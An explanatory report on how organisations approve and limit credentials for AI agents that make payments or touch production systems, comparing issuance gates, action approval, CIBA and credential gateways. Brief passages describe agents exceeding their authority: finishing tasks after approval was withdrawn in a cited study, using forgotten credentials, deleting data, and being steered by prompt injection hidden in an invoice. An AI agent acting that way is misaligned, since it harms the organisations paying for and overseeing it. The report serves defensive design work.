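# Human approval of credentials for AI agents that reach money, personal data or production systems

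## How an AI agent gets its credentials, and where a person can be asked

An AI agent is software in which a language model works out the steps of a task and then carries them out in other systems, for example by reading a mailbox, querying a database, changing a configuration or sending a payment. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent needs access to those systems. Most of the systems worth connecting it to are ones an organisation guards, such as a bank ledger, patient records or the servers behind a live service. Each requires a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof that the holder may connect or act. Credentials include passwords, certificates, access tokens and API keys (long strings of characters that one program sends to another to gain access).

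An organisation can ask a person for approval at several points before an agent receives its credential. Organisations disagree about which point to choose, and much of the disagreement comes from how agents work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a body that maintains widely used sign-in standards), distinguishes agents from traditional software by how their actions are decided. An agent acts on choices that the model makes while it runs, whereas traditional software follows rules that a programmer fixed beforehand. Whoever approves an agent's access is therefore approving it for steps that nobody has specified yet.

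For example, an accounts-payable agent at an imaginary manufacturing company reads suppliers' invoices, matches each one to a purchase order in the company's ledger, and pays those that match.

### Four kinds of credential

The fastest way to get that agent working is for a clerk to give it her own login. The agent can then do everything she can, including work unrelated to invoices. The ledger records its actions under her name, so after a bad payment nobody can tell from the log which of them made it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes giving an agent a person's login as already a common pattern. Running the agent on the clerk's laptop under her user account has much the same effect.

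A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, which is an improvement because the log can then distinguish software from people. But if the invoice agent, a reporting script and the nightly backup all sign in as "finance", the log doesn't show which program acted, and the account needs enough permissions for all three jobs.

Many prototype agents use a long-lived API key. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that the key does not prove who is calling, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. It also tends to give access to the whole service, and developers often leave it in plain text in configuration files and logs. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues add that organisations revoke such keys by hand and irregularly.

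All these writers favour giving the agent an access token issued under its own identity. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that carries a stated set of permissions. These permissions are called its scope, and they specify which resources and operations the agent may use, within what limits and for how long. The ledger's log then records actions under the agent's name. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, but a technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a cryptographic key, so the copy alone is of little use. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on keeping tokens away from attackers. Even a well-protected token can have too broad a scope, though. A typical scope reads something like "create payments", and Surapani and colleagues observe that such labels leave out the purpose of the task and the permitted recipients.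 Newer extensions to the standards can carry these details for a single transaction, but they do not solve the harder problem of turning "pay what's due this week" into limits that a ledger can enforce.

### Identity and authority

Every call the agent makes goes through two separate checks. Authentication establishes which agent is calling, and authorization decides whether that agent may take the requested action for this person at this time. An accounts-payable agent may authenticate to the ledger and still not be authorized to change a supplier's bank details.

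Keeping the checks separate also solves what Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox, in which an agent needs a credential to ask for a credential. In their solution, the platform an agent runs on gives it a first credential at startup, which proves what it is and lets it ask for more. SPIFFE, an existing framework for giving running programs a cryptographic identity, works roughly like this and automatically replaces the credential at short intervals. The agent receives authority to access the ledger later, in a different credential, after a check of the user, the policy and the request.

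The first credential should carry little power because the agent needs it every time it starts, before anyone has stated a task. If it could also make payments, a thief who stole it or an agent that had gone wrong could bypass every later check. With a weak first credential, the thief could only submit a request, which a rule or a person can refuse.

Surapani and colleagues treat a model's choice to make a payment as only a proposal and leave the decision to a separate system, because they consider language models unreliable judges of what they are allowed to do.

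### Five stages, from registration to revocation

Before an agent gets any access, the company registers it by recording an identifier, a purpose, a list of permitted tools and a named owner, in this case the accounts-payable manager. Surapani and colleagues would also record the model, its stored memory, its right to create further agents and the thresholds for human approval. The manager decides whether the agent should exist and whether she will answer for it. She knows the job she wants done, but she has seen no invoices or requests, and what she knows about the agent can go out of date. If someone connects it to outgoing email in March, the tool list she approved in January no longer describes it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend a fresh approval whenever the tools change. They also warn about "shadow agents", which are never registered, so nobody is asked to approve them.

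Next the agent receives an entitlement, a standing right to obtain certain credentials. The finance controller, who is responsible for the ledger, might let it read invoices and purchase orders and create payments of up to $25,000 to suppliers already on file. The agent still cannot pay anyone, since no credential exists yet. At this point the controller can judge how much harm the agent could do if it misused all of these permissions, but not which suppliers it will pay or how often it will use the entitlement. She also has to guess how much access the work will take. The agent will stall at month end if she allows too little, and any access it doesn't need could be misused.

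Issuance is the moment when a system creates and releases a credential. For example, when a clerk tells the agent to pay the invoices due this week, the agent uses its first credential to prove its identity to an authorization server, the service that creates access tokens. It asks for fifteen minutes' permission to read the invoices and create payments. The server checks the request against the entitlement and either creates the token or refuses. A short-lived token created for one task, when the task needs it, is called a just-in-time credential. In some designs the server releases the token to a gateway, a service that holds credentials and makes the calls, so the agent never holds them.

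A person could decide at this point whether this token should be issued. This is the first time the approver can see a specific task, with a requester, a list of permissions and an end time. The approver can't review the payments yet. The agent may not have opened the invoices, and the token will allow any call within its scope, including calls the clerk didn't have in mind. South describes a protocol, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that sends the approval request to the approver's phone while the agent continues with other work.

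At 10:40 the agent uses the token to ask the ledger to pay $18,400 to a packaging supplier, into a particular bank account. Anyone who reviews the payment now can see the payee, the amount, the account number and the invoice behind them. The reviewer may still be unable to tell whether the invoice is genuine, or whether hidden text in the PDF steered the agent towards that account, an attack known as prompt injection. It is also hard to see the total of many small payments when reviewing just one, and Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such totals among the main gaps in current systems. A call with a valid token goes straight through unless the gateway or the ledger holds it long enough for someone to answer.

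The token expires after fifteen minutes without anyone having to decide. The manager, or a security team that has noticed odd behaviour, can also cancel a token early, suspend the agent or retire it permanently. They have more information than anyone had at earlier stages, because the log now shows what the agent did, but it is too late to stop payments that have already left the bank. They may also not know whether the agent still has some authority, since cancelling one token does not necessarily cancel others that a system derived from it. South adds that an agent can keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems after an organisation revokes its credentials, and he recommends deleting the identity everywhere. Because cancellation can be slow to spread, he also suggests capping the number of operations a credential allows. For example, a token limited to twenty payments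 can make no more than twenty, even if the problem is noticed late.

The later a person is asked to approve an agent's access, the more they know about what they are approving, but the less each approval covers. A manager's approval when the agent is registered may cover years of work, while approval given at the time of a payment covers only that payment.

### Recording who acts for whom

When the clerk said "pay what's due this week", she delegated some of her authority to the agent. An agent can also delegate to another agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020) gave OAuth, the family of standards behind most screens where you approve an app's access to your account, a way to record delegation. It distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the agent impersonates the clerk, the two are indistinguishable to the ledger. Under delegation, the agent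 keeps its own identity and can be identified in the ledger as her representative.

The clerk has a token from signing in, and the agent has its own. To make the exchange, the agent sends both to the authorization server, hers as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It can also specify the service where the new token will be used and the scope requested. The server validates both tokens and, if policy allows, returns a new one, which can be narrower than the clerk's and can last as little as a minute. One field in the new token identifies the clerk and another, labelled "act", identifies the agent. The ledger can then log the payment as made by the accounts-payable agent on behalf of this clerk, and it can refuse the agent actions that it would allow her.

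The record can omit one of the parties, because the actor token is optional and the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both. The scope can also be wider than intended. For example, an agent that asks for "read" and "create" at both the ledger and the bank's payment service is asking for both permissions in both places. A token that names the clerk shows whose authority the agent is using, but it is not evidence that she looked at the $18,400 payment and agreed to it.

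Delegation is harder to manage when the chain includes more than one agent. If the accounts-payable agent hands scanned invoices to a second agent for reading, it should pass on the right to read them but not the right to pay. Token exchange allows a token to contain a nested list of earlier actors. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that it sets no common rules for preserving and validating that list from one exchange to the next. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar lack of consistency across token types. Both texts are drafts that propose fixes. Until something like them is widely adopted, the ledger at the end of a chain may name the last agent but not the clerk at the start.

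### Why agents strain older practice

Companies have given credentials to software for decades, and Fisher and Galluzzo insist that most of the problems with agents are old ones. South also thinks existing standards work well when one agent uses several tools inside one organisation while its user is present. The accounts-payable agent starts out close to that case but no longer fits it when it deals with an outside bank or works overnight without its user present.

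Older practice is designed for accounts that come and go slowly. The identity system creates a login when human resources adds an employee, and somebody closes it years later. An agent may exist only for one task, and another agent may have created it. A conventional service account runs a stable program against a fixed set of resources, so an administrator can list what the program needs. An agent picks its tools as it works, and the number of available tools is growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with broad access may delete a dataset while taking an unexpected path, and that even a tightly restricted agent may find and use a forgotten credential.

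The instructions are also looser. A click on a button marked "pay" leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. South contrasts this with a scanned invoice and a spoken command, from which the agent has to infer both the task and the limits of its authority. Agents can also make calls too quickly for a person to consider each one. In another of South's examples, a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards the best-performing campaigns may set off hundreds of calls within seconds.

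*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released on 5 February 2026. Booth and colleagues argue that because agents decide and act with limited human supervision, the scale and range of what software does could grow exponentially, so organisations need to work out how identification, authentication and authorization apply to agents. They put most of this to the public as questions. How can an organisation hold an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment? This is the finance controller's difficulty with the entitlement. How should an organisation issue, update and revoke an agent's keys? How can an agent prove its authority for one specific action? How can a system tie the agent's identity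 to a human's, so that an approval can be traced to the person who gave it? The project covers only agents inside enterprises and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October with ten principles, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. In Biometric Update's summary, the principles make every agent an accountable identity of its own, keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and bring people in when the stakes rise. That last phrase would fit a question at issuance as well as one at the moment of payment. NIST concedes that current technology does not yet fully meet every principle, and a practice guide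 with worked examples is still to come. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, continues to invite comments. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.)

Organisations have taken three positions on when a person should give approval. Supporters of an issuance gate want a named person to approve each request for a high-risk credential before any system creates it. Supporters of action approval want a person to approve each consequential operation just before it runs, whatever credential the agent already has. Supporters of pre-approved policy want people to approve written limits once and let software issue credentials within them.

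## The case for approving each high-risk credential before it is issued

Suppose a forged invoice misleads the accounts-payable agent, or the agent misreads the clerk's instruction. It still can't pay anyone without a token that permits payments. If the finance controller refuses to approve that token, the authorization server doesn't issue it and the agent sends no money. She doesn't need to know what went wrong. Refusing a credential prevents every misuse of it, including those that nobody thought to write a rule against.

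Checking each action takes more work than approving a credential, for the same protection. Someone must first list the consequential operations, and any operation missing from the list goes through unchecked. An administrator's token for a cloud account may allow thousands of operations, some of them obscure. Each system that the token reaches must also be able to hold a call while a person decides. An old ledger may have no way to do this, whereas refusing a credential requires no change to the ledger.

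Approving credentials also requires fewer decisions than approving each action. South's advertising agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds, but it could make them all with one token, so a reviewer would decide once. This should reduce approval fatigue, the decline in attention that sets in when requests are frequent and mostly harmless. Because the controller decides before the agent acts, the company also knows who accepted the risk. After a bad payment, an investigator can ask her why she agreed. If software had issued the token under a general rule, the investigator could only ask whoever wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier.

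Supporters of human approval want it only for high-risk credentials. Okta's *AI Agents in the Enterprise*, a white paper from a company that sells identity software, recommends sorting permissions into those that software grants automatically, those that need approval and those that no agent may have. Permission to read purchase orders might be granted automatically, while permission to create payments might need approval. The argument assumes that the agent has no other way to get access. If it can find an old API key in a configuration file, refusing it a new credential achieves nothing.

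### From request to expiry

Companies already use this kind of approval for human administrators and call it just-in-time privileged access. For example, an engineer who needs to repair a live database gets access after a colleague approves, and that access expires after an hour. An agent can get credentials the same way.

On Thursday morning the accounts-payable agent requests its fifteen-minute payment token. The request includes the name of the clerk who set the task and a reason, "weekly supplier run". The approver needs the reason to check whether the token's scope fits the task.

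The access system looks up who may approve payment credentials and removes the requester from the list. This enforces separation of duties, the rule that no one may approve their own request. The system should exclude the clerk as well as the agent, because the agent is asking on her behalf. The request then goes to the controller, preferably by a route the agent can't influence, such as a notification on the controller's phone.

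If the scope looks too wide, the controller refuses the request and the agent can ask again for less access. The server creates the token and releases it to the agent or to a gateway only after she approves, so a thief has no token to steal while the request waits. The system records who asked, for what and why, and who approved and when. The token expires after fifteen minutes. If the controller is in a meeting and never answers, the request expires and the suppliers go unpaid for now.

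### Approving a token without seeing the payments

One objection is that the controller must decide before she can see any payments, so her approval would also cover a payment to a thief whose invoice is in the batch.

Supporters reply that she can judge the worst-case loss, the largest damage the scope would allow, without predicting the agent's behaviour. If the token permits twenty payments of up to $25,000 each, the agent could send $500,000 in fifteen minutes, and she may refuse on that figure alone. The agent could then read the invoices with a read-only token, which software can issue without human approval, and come back with a request that names nine suppliers and a total of $61,000. The worst case would then be $61,000, paid to companies she recognises.

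Some products already support limits of this kind. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used system for storing and issuing secrets, can require each agent to present a signed token with a field describing the access it is requesting for the task. By default, Vault rejects an agent's request if this field is missing.

The reply works where an organisation can divide the permission finely. It is much weaker for an agent that repairs a live database, since the agent must be able to delete rows and nobody can write a scope that specifies in advance which rows would be wrong to delete. The reply is also awkward for supporters of the gate, because the more exactly a request describes the payments, the more the controller's decision resembles approval of the payments themselves.

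### Three systems that already do this

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, gives each AI agent its own identity and groups permissions into bundles called access packages. An agent or its sponsor can request a package for the agent, or an administrator can assign one directly. The organisation names the approvers and chooses one, two or three stages of approval. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package*, one approver at each stage is enough, nobody may approve their own request, and Entra automatically denies a request that nobody approves within a set number of days. Access has an end date, and Entra notifies the sponsor shortly before it. The sponsor can then ask for an extension if the policy allows one, which may start a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses its access.

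An approver in Entra approves something closer to an entitlement than a credential. Once she approves a package for thirty days, the agent can obtain tokens throughout that period without her approving each one. Administrators can also grant permissions once to a "blueprint", the template from which a company creates its agents, and every agent made from it inherits those permissions. An agent created later may therefore have access that nobody considered for that particular agent.

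Vault comes closer to a true issuance gate. In HashiCorp's *Use control groups for authorization*, a client that asks for a protected secret receives a temporary "wrapping token" instead. The client gives a reference number to the approvers, who use it to find and authorize the request. Once enough members of the right groups have approved, the client exchanges the wrapping token for the secret. OpenBao's *Control groups*, the guide to an open-source counterpart of Vault, explains that the server stores the original request and runs it only at the exchange. A new certificate is therefore created only after people approve it, while a stored password already exists and the gate only controls its release.

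Vault gives approvers little information about a request. In the worked example in HashiCorp's *Manage access to Vault with joint controller authorization*, the approver sees the requester's name and the location of the data, but no reason for the request. The wrapping token in that example lasts 24 hours, and administrators can set a shorter limit. OpenBao does not notify approvers, so an agent would have to find and message its own approver. Control groups apply to any client whose policy includes them, and that client could be an agent. But HashiCorp's announcement of agent support in Vault Enterprise 2.1 doesn't mention control groups or human approval, so a company would need to test whether control groups work with the new agent support.

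Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* doesn't mention AI agents either, but the product accepts requests from service accounts, so an agent that runs under one could use it. An administrator decides who may request access, which roles they may receive, the maximum duration, and whether they must give a reason and get approval. The requester can ask for less than the administrator has allowed. After approval, the system adds the role to the account and later removes it. If nobody answers a request within 24 hours, it expires and the requester has to submit a new one.

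Google also allows service accounts to approve requests. Such an account can check a request against a support ticket and approve it without a person, which Google recommends as a way of "eliminating slow manual checks". An organisation that wants a named person's consent has to leave this option off for its high-risk roles. If the option is on, the organisation has in effect adopted a pre-approved policy, even though its logs still record an approval for each request.

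### What waiting does to requests

With these time limits, a fifteen-minute task may wait a day for permission to start. Entra can take even longer if an organisation wants a substitute to step in when the first approver doesn't answer. It waits at least a day before forwarding the request to the substitute, and the overall deadline must be at least four days.

A team that has missed a deadline or two may well ask for ninety days next time, and for every permission it might need. The gate would then encourage the broad, long-lived access it exists to prevent. Okta describes developers who approve every request from a coding agent to keep up their pace, and so give it administrator-level access they would never give a human contractor. Okta offers no figures for how common this is, and it sells products meant to fix the problem. Teams may also bypass the gate. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages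 for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that without access packages, agents receive permissions through direct assignments, which lack expiry dates, approval and audit controls.

Organisations can make both temptations harder to act on. Google's administrators set a maximum duration in advance, so nobody can ask for ninety days. Microsoft's *Enforce policy approval settings for admins* (2024) announced a change to stop Global Administrators, the most powerful kind in Entra, from bypassing the approval stage for access packages. Some waiting can also be avoided, since the supplier run happens every week and the agent can ask ahead of time, on Wednesday.

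Those measures work for tasks that are rare or predictable, but they don't help an agent that needs access at three in the morning to restart a failed server. A cap on duration also doesn't stop a team from requesting the widest scope available. The measures also don't make it practical to review large numbers of agents. Microsoft says manual oversight "isn't possible" with thousands or perhaps millions of them, and it recommends access packages partly because a single approval process can cover a bundle of permissions. This reduces the number of decisions, but the approver of a large bundle knows less about how the agent will use each permission.

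### Choosing the approver

As the agent's owner, the accounts-payable manager knows most about its work. Microsoft Entra gives agents a sponsor for much the same purpose, a person accountable for decisions about the agent's lifecycle and access. If a sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes automatically to that person's manager, so the agent always has a named sponsor, although the new one may know nothing about it. Vault may list no owner for an agent, because the owner field in HashiCorp's *Agent registry* is optional.

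The agent's owner is a poor choice as sole approver because she wants the work done. If she tells the agent to request a token and then approves the request, nobody else has looked at it. She has still satisfied a rule against approving one's own requests, because the request came from the agent's account.

The finance controller is a better choice. She owns the resource, knows what a bad payment would cost, and would have to explain any loss. But she probably doesn't know which other credentials the agent holds. An agent that can both read customer records and send outside email is more dangerous than someone would expect from looking at either permission alone, and the security team is better placed to notice the combination. Microsoft suggests a similar sequence of approvals for packages that include confidential material, starting with a manager, then the resource owner, then a security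 reviewer who may know of risks the owner doesn't.

For most high-risk credentials, the resource owner should make the decision, and the agent's owner should have to explain the need. Choosing an approver by seniority is less reliable. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator must approve an agent that needs application permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft data. These administrators understand the directory but may know little about why an accounts-payable agent needs to read mailboxes.

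A second approver protects against a careless or dishonest first one, and against an attacker who has taken over the first approver's account. Google recommends a second approver for changes to critical infrastructure and access to sensitive data, and allows two successive levels of approval with up to five approvals at each. In one HashiCorp example, reading European customers' orders requires approval from two members of the security group, who check that there is a valid business reason. In another, changing a database's configuration requires approval from one database administrator and one member of the security group. The second example is the better model for agents, because two people with the same training are likely to miss the same things.

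However, one person can sometimes give both approvals. Under HashiCorp's rules, a single authorization from someone who belongs to two of the required groups counts for both. A database administrator who is also in the security group could therefore satisfy the second example alone. Companies that rely on two-person approval need to make sure no one belongs to both groups.

Emergencies need an exception, since a company can't leave a live service down until an approver is available. Google lets administrators name emergency responders who receive access without approval, and suggests requiring them to state a reason. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes how one software company uses Google's product. Its staff need sign-off from a peer or manager during business hours, but get full access without approval during on-call hours. That access is still temporary, and the company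 audits it.

That arrangement makes sense for engineers but is risky to extend to agents. If on-call hours are everything outside a forty-hour week, nobody has to approve anything for 128 of the week's 168 hours, when agents are most likely to be working unattended. An agent that could declare an emergency could also be tricked into declaring a false one. It would be safer to give emergency access only to people, who can then decide what the agent may do.

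### Permissions that no approver can grant

Microsoft doesn't let administrators give agents some permissions, even if they want to. An agent in Entra can't be a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator, and it can't hold any role the customer has created. It also can't have certain Graph permissions, such as full control of all user accounts. Microsoft says many of these powers are designed for "a human administrator with careful intent", while an agent works quickly and at scale and could delete users or change security settings unexpectedly.

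Unlike an approval gate, a fixed refusal can't fail because an approver is tired or hurried. But it blocks only what is on the list, and Microsoft's list is fairly short. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports an independent test in which the firm tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97, about 9 percent, and allowed 944, including six Graph permissions that Compass Security classes as dangerous. The firm also saw no limits on the roles, including owner, that an agent could hold over resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's own list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and Billing Administrator, which both carry significant powers. Organisations will need to add their own refusals and send much of what remains to an approver.

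Vault lets customers write such refusals as "ceiling policies", which cap what an agent can do regardless of what its user is allowed to do. But the cap applies only when the agent acts for someone else. For an agent working overnight under its own identity, HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?* lists only the agent's ordinary permissions and the limits in its token.

### Damage that outlasts the token

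Approvers find short-lived tokens more reassuring than they should. When the accounts-payable token expires after fifteen minutes, the payments the agent made with it are not reversed. If the token also allowed changes to supplier records, the agent could have replaced a supplier's bank details in the first minute. The next month, someone else with a different, valid token would send that supplier's money to the wrong account. A fifteen-minute token that can create new logins is worse, because the logins may work for years.

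Expiry limits how long an agent can go on causing harm and stops a thief from using a stolen token after it expires, but harm done before then can outlast the credential. Approvers should therefore treat a credential as high-risk if it permits changes that are hard to undo, even if it expires quickly, and organisations should not let ordinary task tokens create further credentials.

An approval can also go out of date while the agent is still working. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined seventeen security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval was valid at first, but something then changed, such as the contents of a script that a person had approved, and the product still accepted the old approval.

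His remedy is to check authority again just as a change becomes permanent. The service making the change must confirm that the approval is still in force, that it covers this exact operation and target, and that the facts behind it still hold. A single approval must meet all these conditions. Suppose an owner approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the owner approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. Software that looks separately for an approval in force and an approval of version 8 will find both and make the change, even though the only approval still in force is for version 7.

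Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice such changes on their own. He gave five language models tasks with instructions that stated the authorization rule. Without a notice that their authority had changed, all five usually finished the task anyway, even when they had a tool that would have shown them the change. Prompt notices prevented nearly all the unauthorized changes by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. In a set of coding tasks, a service that checked only the state of the files published all twelve changes to production after the owner had withdrawn approval. A service that checked the approval as it published blocked all twelve, and in eleven of those cases the agent then published to a test environment where it had permission.

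This gives supporters of the issuance gate a good partial reply. Software makes the final check, which added less than a millisecond on average in his tests, so the controller can decide once, at issuance, and a later withdrawal will still take effect. But every change has to pass through a service that makes the check, and her approval has to be specific enough to compare with each payment. The check also can't correct a mistake in the approval itself. If she approved $18,400 for the packaging supplier and the account number on the request belonged to a thief, the payment would pass the check because it matched her approval.

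## The case for approving the action instead of the credential

A token can do damage only when someone uses it. A company loses money when a particular payment goes out, and a hospital loses control of its records when someone exports a file. Supporters of action approval want a person to decide just before that happens, because the details aren't known until then. For example, a finance controller can compare the account number on a supplier's invoice with the one on file.

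*EP Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) argues that existing controls establish only whether an agent is authorized in general, not whether "this exact action" should happen or which accountable person agreed to it. The paper is a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

Action approval also helps with the database-repair agent, the case where an issuance gate is weakest. An engineer who sees a command that would delete 200,000 customer orders can tell that something is wrong. Refusing an action also disrupts less work than refusing a credential. If the controller refuses the payment token, no supplier gets paid, but if she refuses one suspicious payment, the agent can still pay the other eight.

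### How CIBA works

The protocol that South recommends for reaching an approver, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), was not designed for AI agents. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives examples such as a bank teller confirming a customer's identity and a shopper using her phone to authorize a payment at a till. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts the protocol for financial services.

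Suppose the agent has matched the $18,400 invoice to a purchase order and needs permission to pay it. The service that runs the agent sends a request directly to the authorization server, where it proves its identity, states the scope it wants and identifies the controller as the person who must decide. It can add a "binding message", a short text or code meant to appear both where the task began and on the controller's device, so she can check that the two match.

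The server checks the request and immediately returns a reference number with a time limit, 120 seconds in the standard's example. It has not issued a token yet. The server then contacts the controller on a separate device, usually her phone, where she proves who she is and approves or refuses. The agent's service takes no part in that exchange, so it never handles her password or fingerprint.

Meanwhile the service can check every few seconds for an answer, wait for a notification, or have the server deliver the result directly. If she approves, the server releases an access token. If she refuses, the service receives an error, and if she doesn't answer in time, it has to make a new request. The reference number stops working once the service has exchanged it for a token.

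With CIBA, the controller's consent to a payment can also release the credential. Approving the credential is then equivalent to approving the action if the token's scope is limited to that payment to that account, but a token that permits any payment for an hour also authorizes payments she has not reviewed.

The standard allows either. Its sample reply contains both an access token that lasts 120 seconds and a refresh token, which a service can use to get more access tokens without asking the approver again. According to *User Authorization with CIBA*, from the sign-in software company Auth0, a service gets a refresh token only if it asked for offline access. A company that wants approval for each payment should not allow that request.

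The approver may also see very little. According to *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* from Truora, which sells a fuller prompt, plain CIBA asks a user to authorize a set of scopes with a one-line message. Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* describes an optional extension that sends structured transaction details, so the phone can display "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp". Displaying the amount doesn't enforce it, because Auth0 checks only that the details are of a permitted type. The ledger has to compare the payment with what the controller approved.

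South likes CIBA for agents because an agent can work on other invoices while one payment waits for approval. The March version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group later adopted, recommended CIBA but noted that it fits poorly when the need for approval arises partway through a task. CIBA only lets the agent's side start the approval process.

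*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), still a draft, proposes that the ledger return a challenge when the agent attempts a payment that needs approval. The agent would take the challenge to the authorization server, which would obtain any required approval before issuing a token for that payment. The people who run the ledger would then decide which payments need a person's consent, instead of relying on whoever built the agent to ask.

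### Keeping the credential away from the agent

An agent that already holds a token for creating payments can make them without asking anyone. The blogger embesozzi complains that agents usually "authenticate once… and then act freely". A confirmation box in the agent's own window doesn't change this. Kasselman and colleagues say that an agent must not treat such a box as sufficient authorization, and should instead turn the user's answer into a request for the authorization server to decide.

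Action approval therefore usually needs a gateway. The agent sends its payment instruction to the gateway, which identifies the agent and looks up the rule for that kind of call. If the rule requires a person, the gateway holds the call and sends the controller an approval request. Once she approves, the gateway takes the ledger's credential from a vault (an encrypted store), attaches it to the call and forwards the call to the ledger. The agent receives the ledger's response but never the credential. The gateway must forward exactly the call she approved and refuse any other version.

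OneCLI's *How the Gateway Works* describes a gateway that checks its rules before it decrypts a credential, so it never decrypts one for a blocked call. Permit.io's *Credentials & Connections* describes a gateway that lets nobody, including administrators, read back a stored secret. It sends each secret only to the addresses an operator has listed for it, and tries to remove the secret from any response before the agent sees it. But it encrypts stored credentials only if the customer has turned on its vault, and otherwise keeps them in plain text.

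A gateway can also hold calls for approval on behalf of an old ledger that can't do so itself. South adds that the gateway can accept a modern token from the agent and use the simple API key that the older system expects.

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a March 2026 draft by Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute, compares a gateway with short-lived tokens that the agent uses itself. The gateway isolates credentials best and can inspect every call, but it slows each call, stops everything if it fails, and has to handle the format of every system behind it. Hartman recommends short-lived tokens as the main method and would reserve gateways for high-security settings and services that can't issue such tokens.

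agentgateway (2026), a gateway project, replies that even a short-lived token is a reusable secret inside a system that nobody trusts with one.

A gateway is also an attractive target because it holds so many credentials. Hartman cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to reach AI models, in which tampered software packages collected keys and passwords from the machines that ran them. His design separates the software that decides on requests from the software that holds credentials, so an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the other.

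Hypr's AgentPass combines a gateway with action approval, according to the vendor's account in Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. An agent starts with no permissions and can reach only the tools that its human supervisor's role allows. The gateway keeps the credentials for those tools and issues short-lived session tokens, each for a specific tool. Before a sensitive operation, the supervisor receives a request and approves it with a passkey.

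AgentPass can also find coding agents on employees' computers. On macOS it can route the agents' traffic through the gateway and block it, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports what the agents have done, too late to prevent a deletion. The supervisor may also be the wrong approver, so a company that adopts this model should check whether the ledger's owner can approve large payments instead.

### Requirements for a sound approval

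The approval has to come from a person, through something the agent can't operate. This can be a passkey, a cryptographic key that its owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. *AI Agents Authentication* (Delitz, 2025) explains that the device's operating system handles the unlocking, so an agent running on a server can't do it. If the agent runs on the approver's own laptop, she should approve on a different device.

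The approval also has to cover one exact operation. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Gleb Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a purchase of replacement machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. Tsipursky would cancel the approval and ask again, because the employee agreed to a different purchase. He would show her the recipient, the exact change, the records affected and the money at stake, and let her refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone else. European payment rules already require something similar for many online payments, where the approval must be tied to the amount and payee.

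Each approval should work once and expire soon, and Tsipursky suggests a limit such as five minutes. An employee who approved one payment at ten o'clock has not approved another at eleven, even if she is still logged in. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) proposes a token that would meet all these requirements. A key held in the person's device signs the token, and the signature covers the text she was shown. The token is short-lived, works once and can be limited to a single request. The proposal is still a draft, and the receiving system would have to check the token before acting.

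A fingerprint or face scan proves who gave an approval, but it doesn't determine what that person approved. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Finally Get Access Without the Password* describes a 1Password feature that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, log in to a website without seeing the user's password. The user's fingerprint permits the use of one login for one task, and Claude has to ask again next time. This protects the password well, but the user is approving the use of a credential, which doesn't specify what actions Claude should take once it has logged in.

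Companies may also want proof of an approval that outsiders can check. Schrock notes that the common OAuth mechanisms leave no lasting signature by a named person over the exact action, and proposes a signed receipt that would. An investigator could then establish that the controller approved a payment of $18,400 to a particular account, and not just the issuing of a fifteen-minute token. Schrock treats the receipt only as evidence, so an authorization server still has to decide whether to allow the payment.

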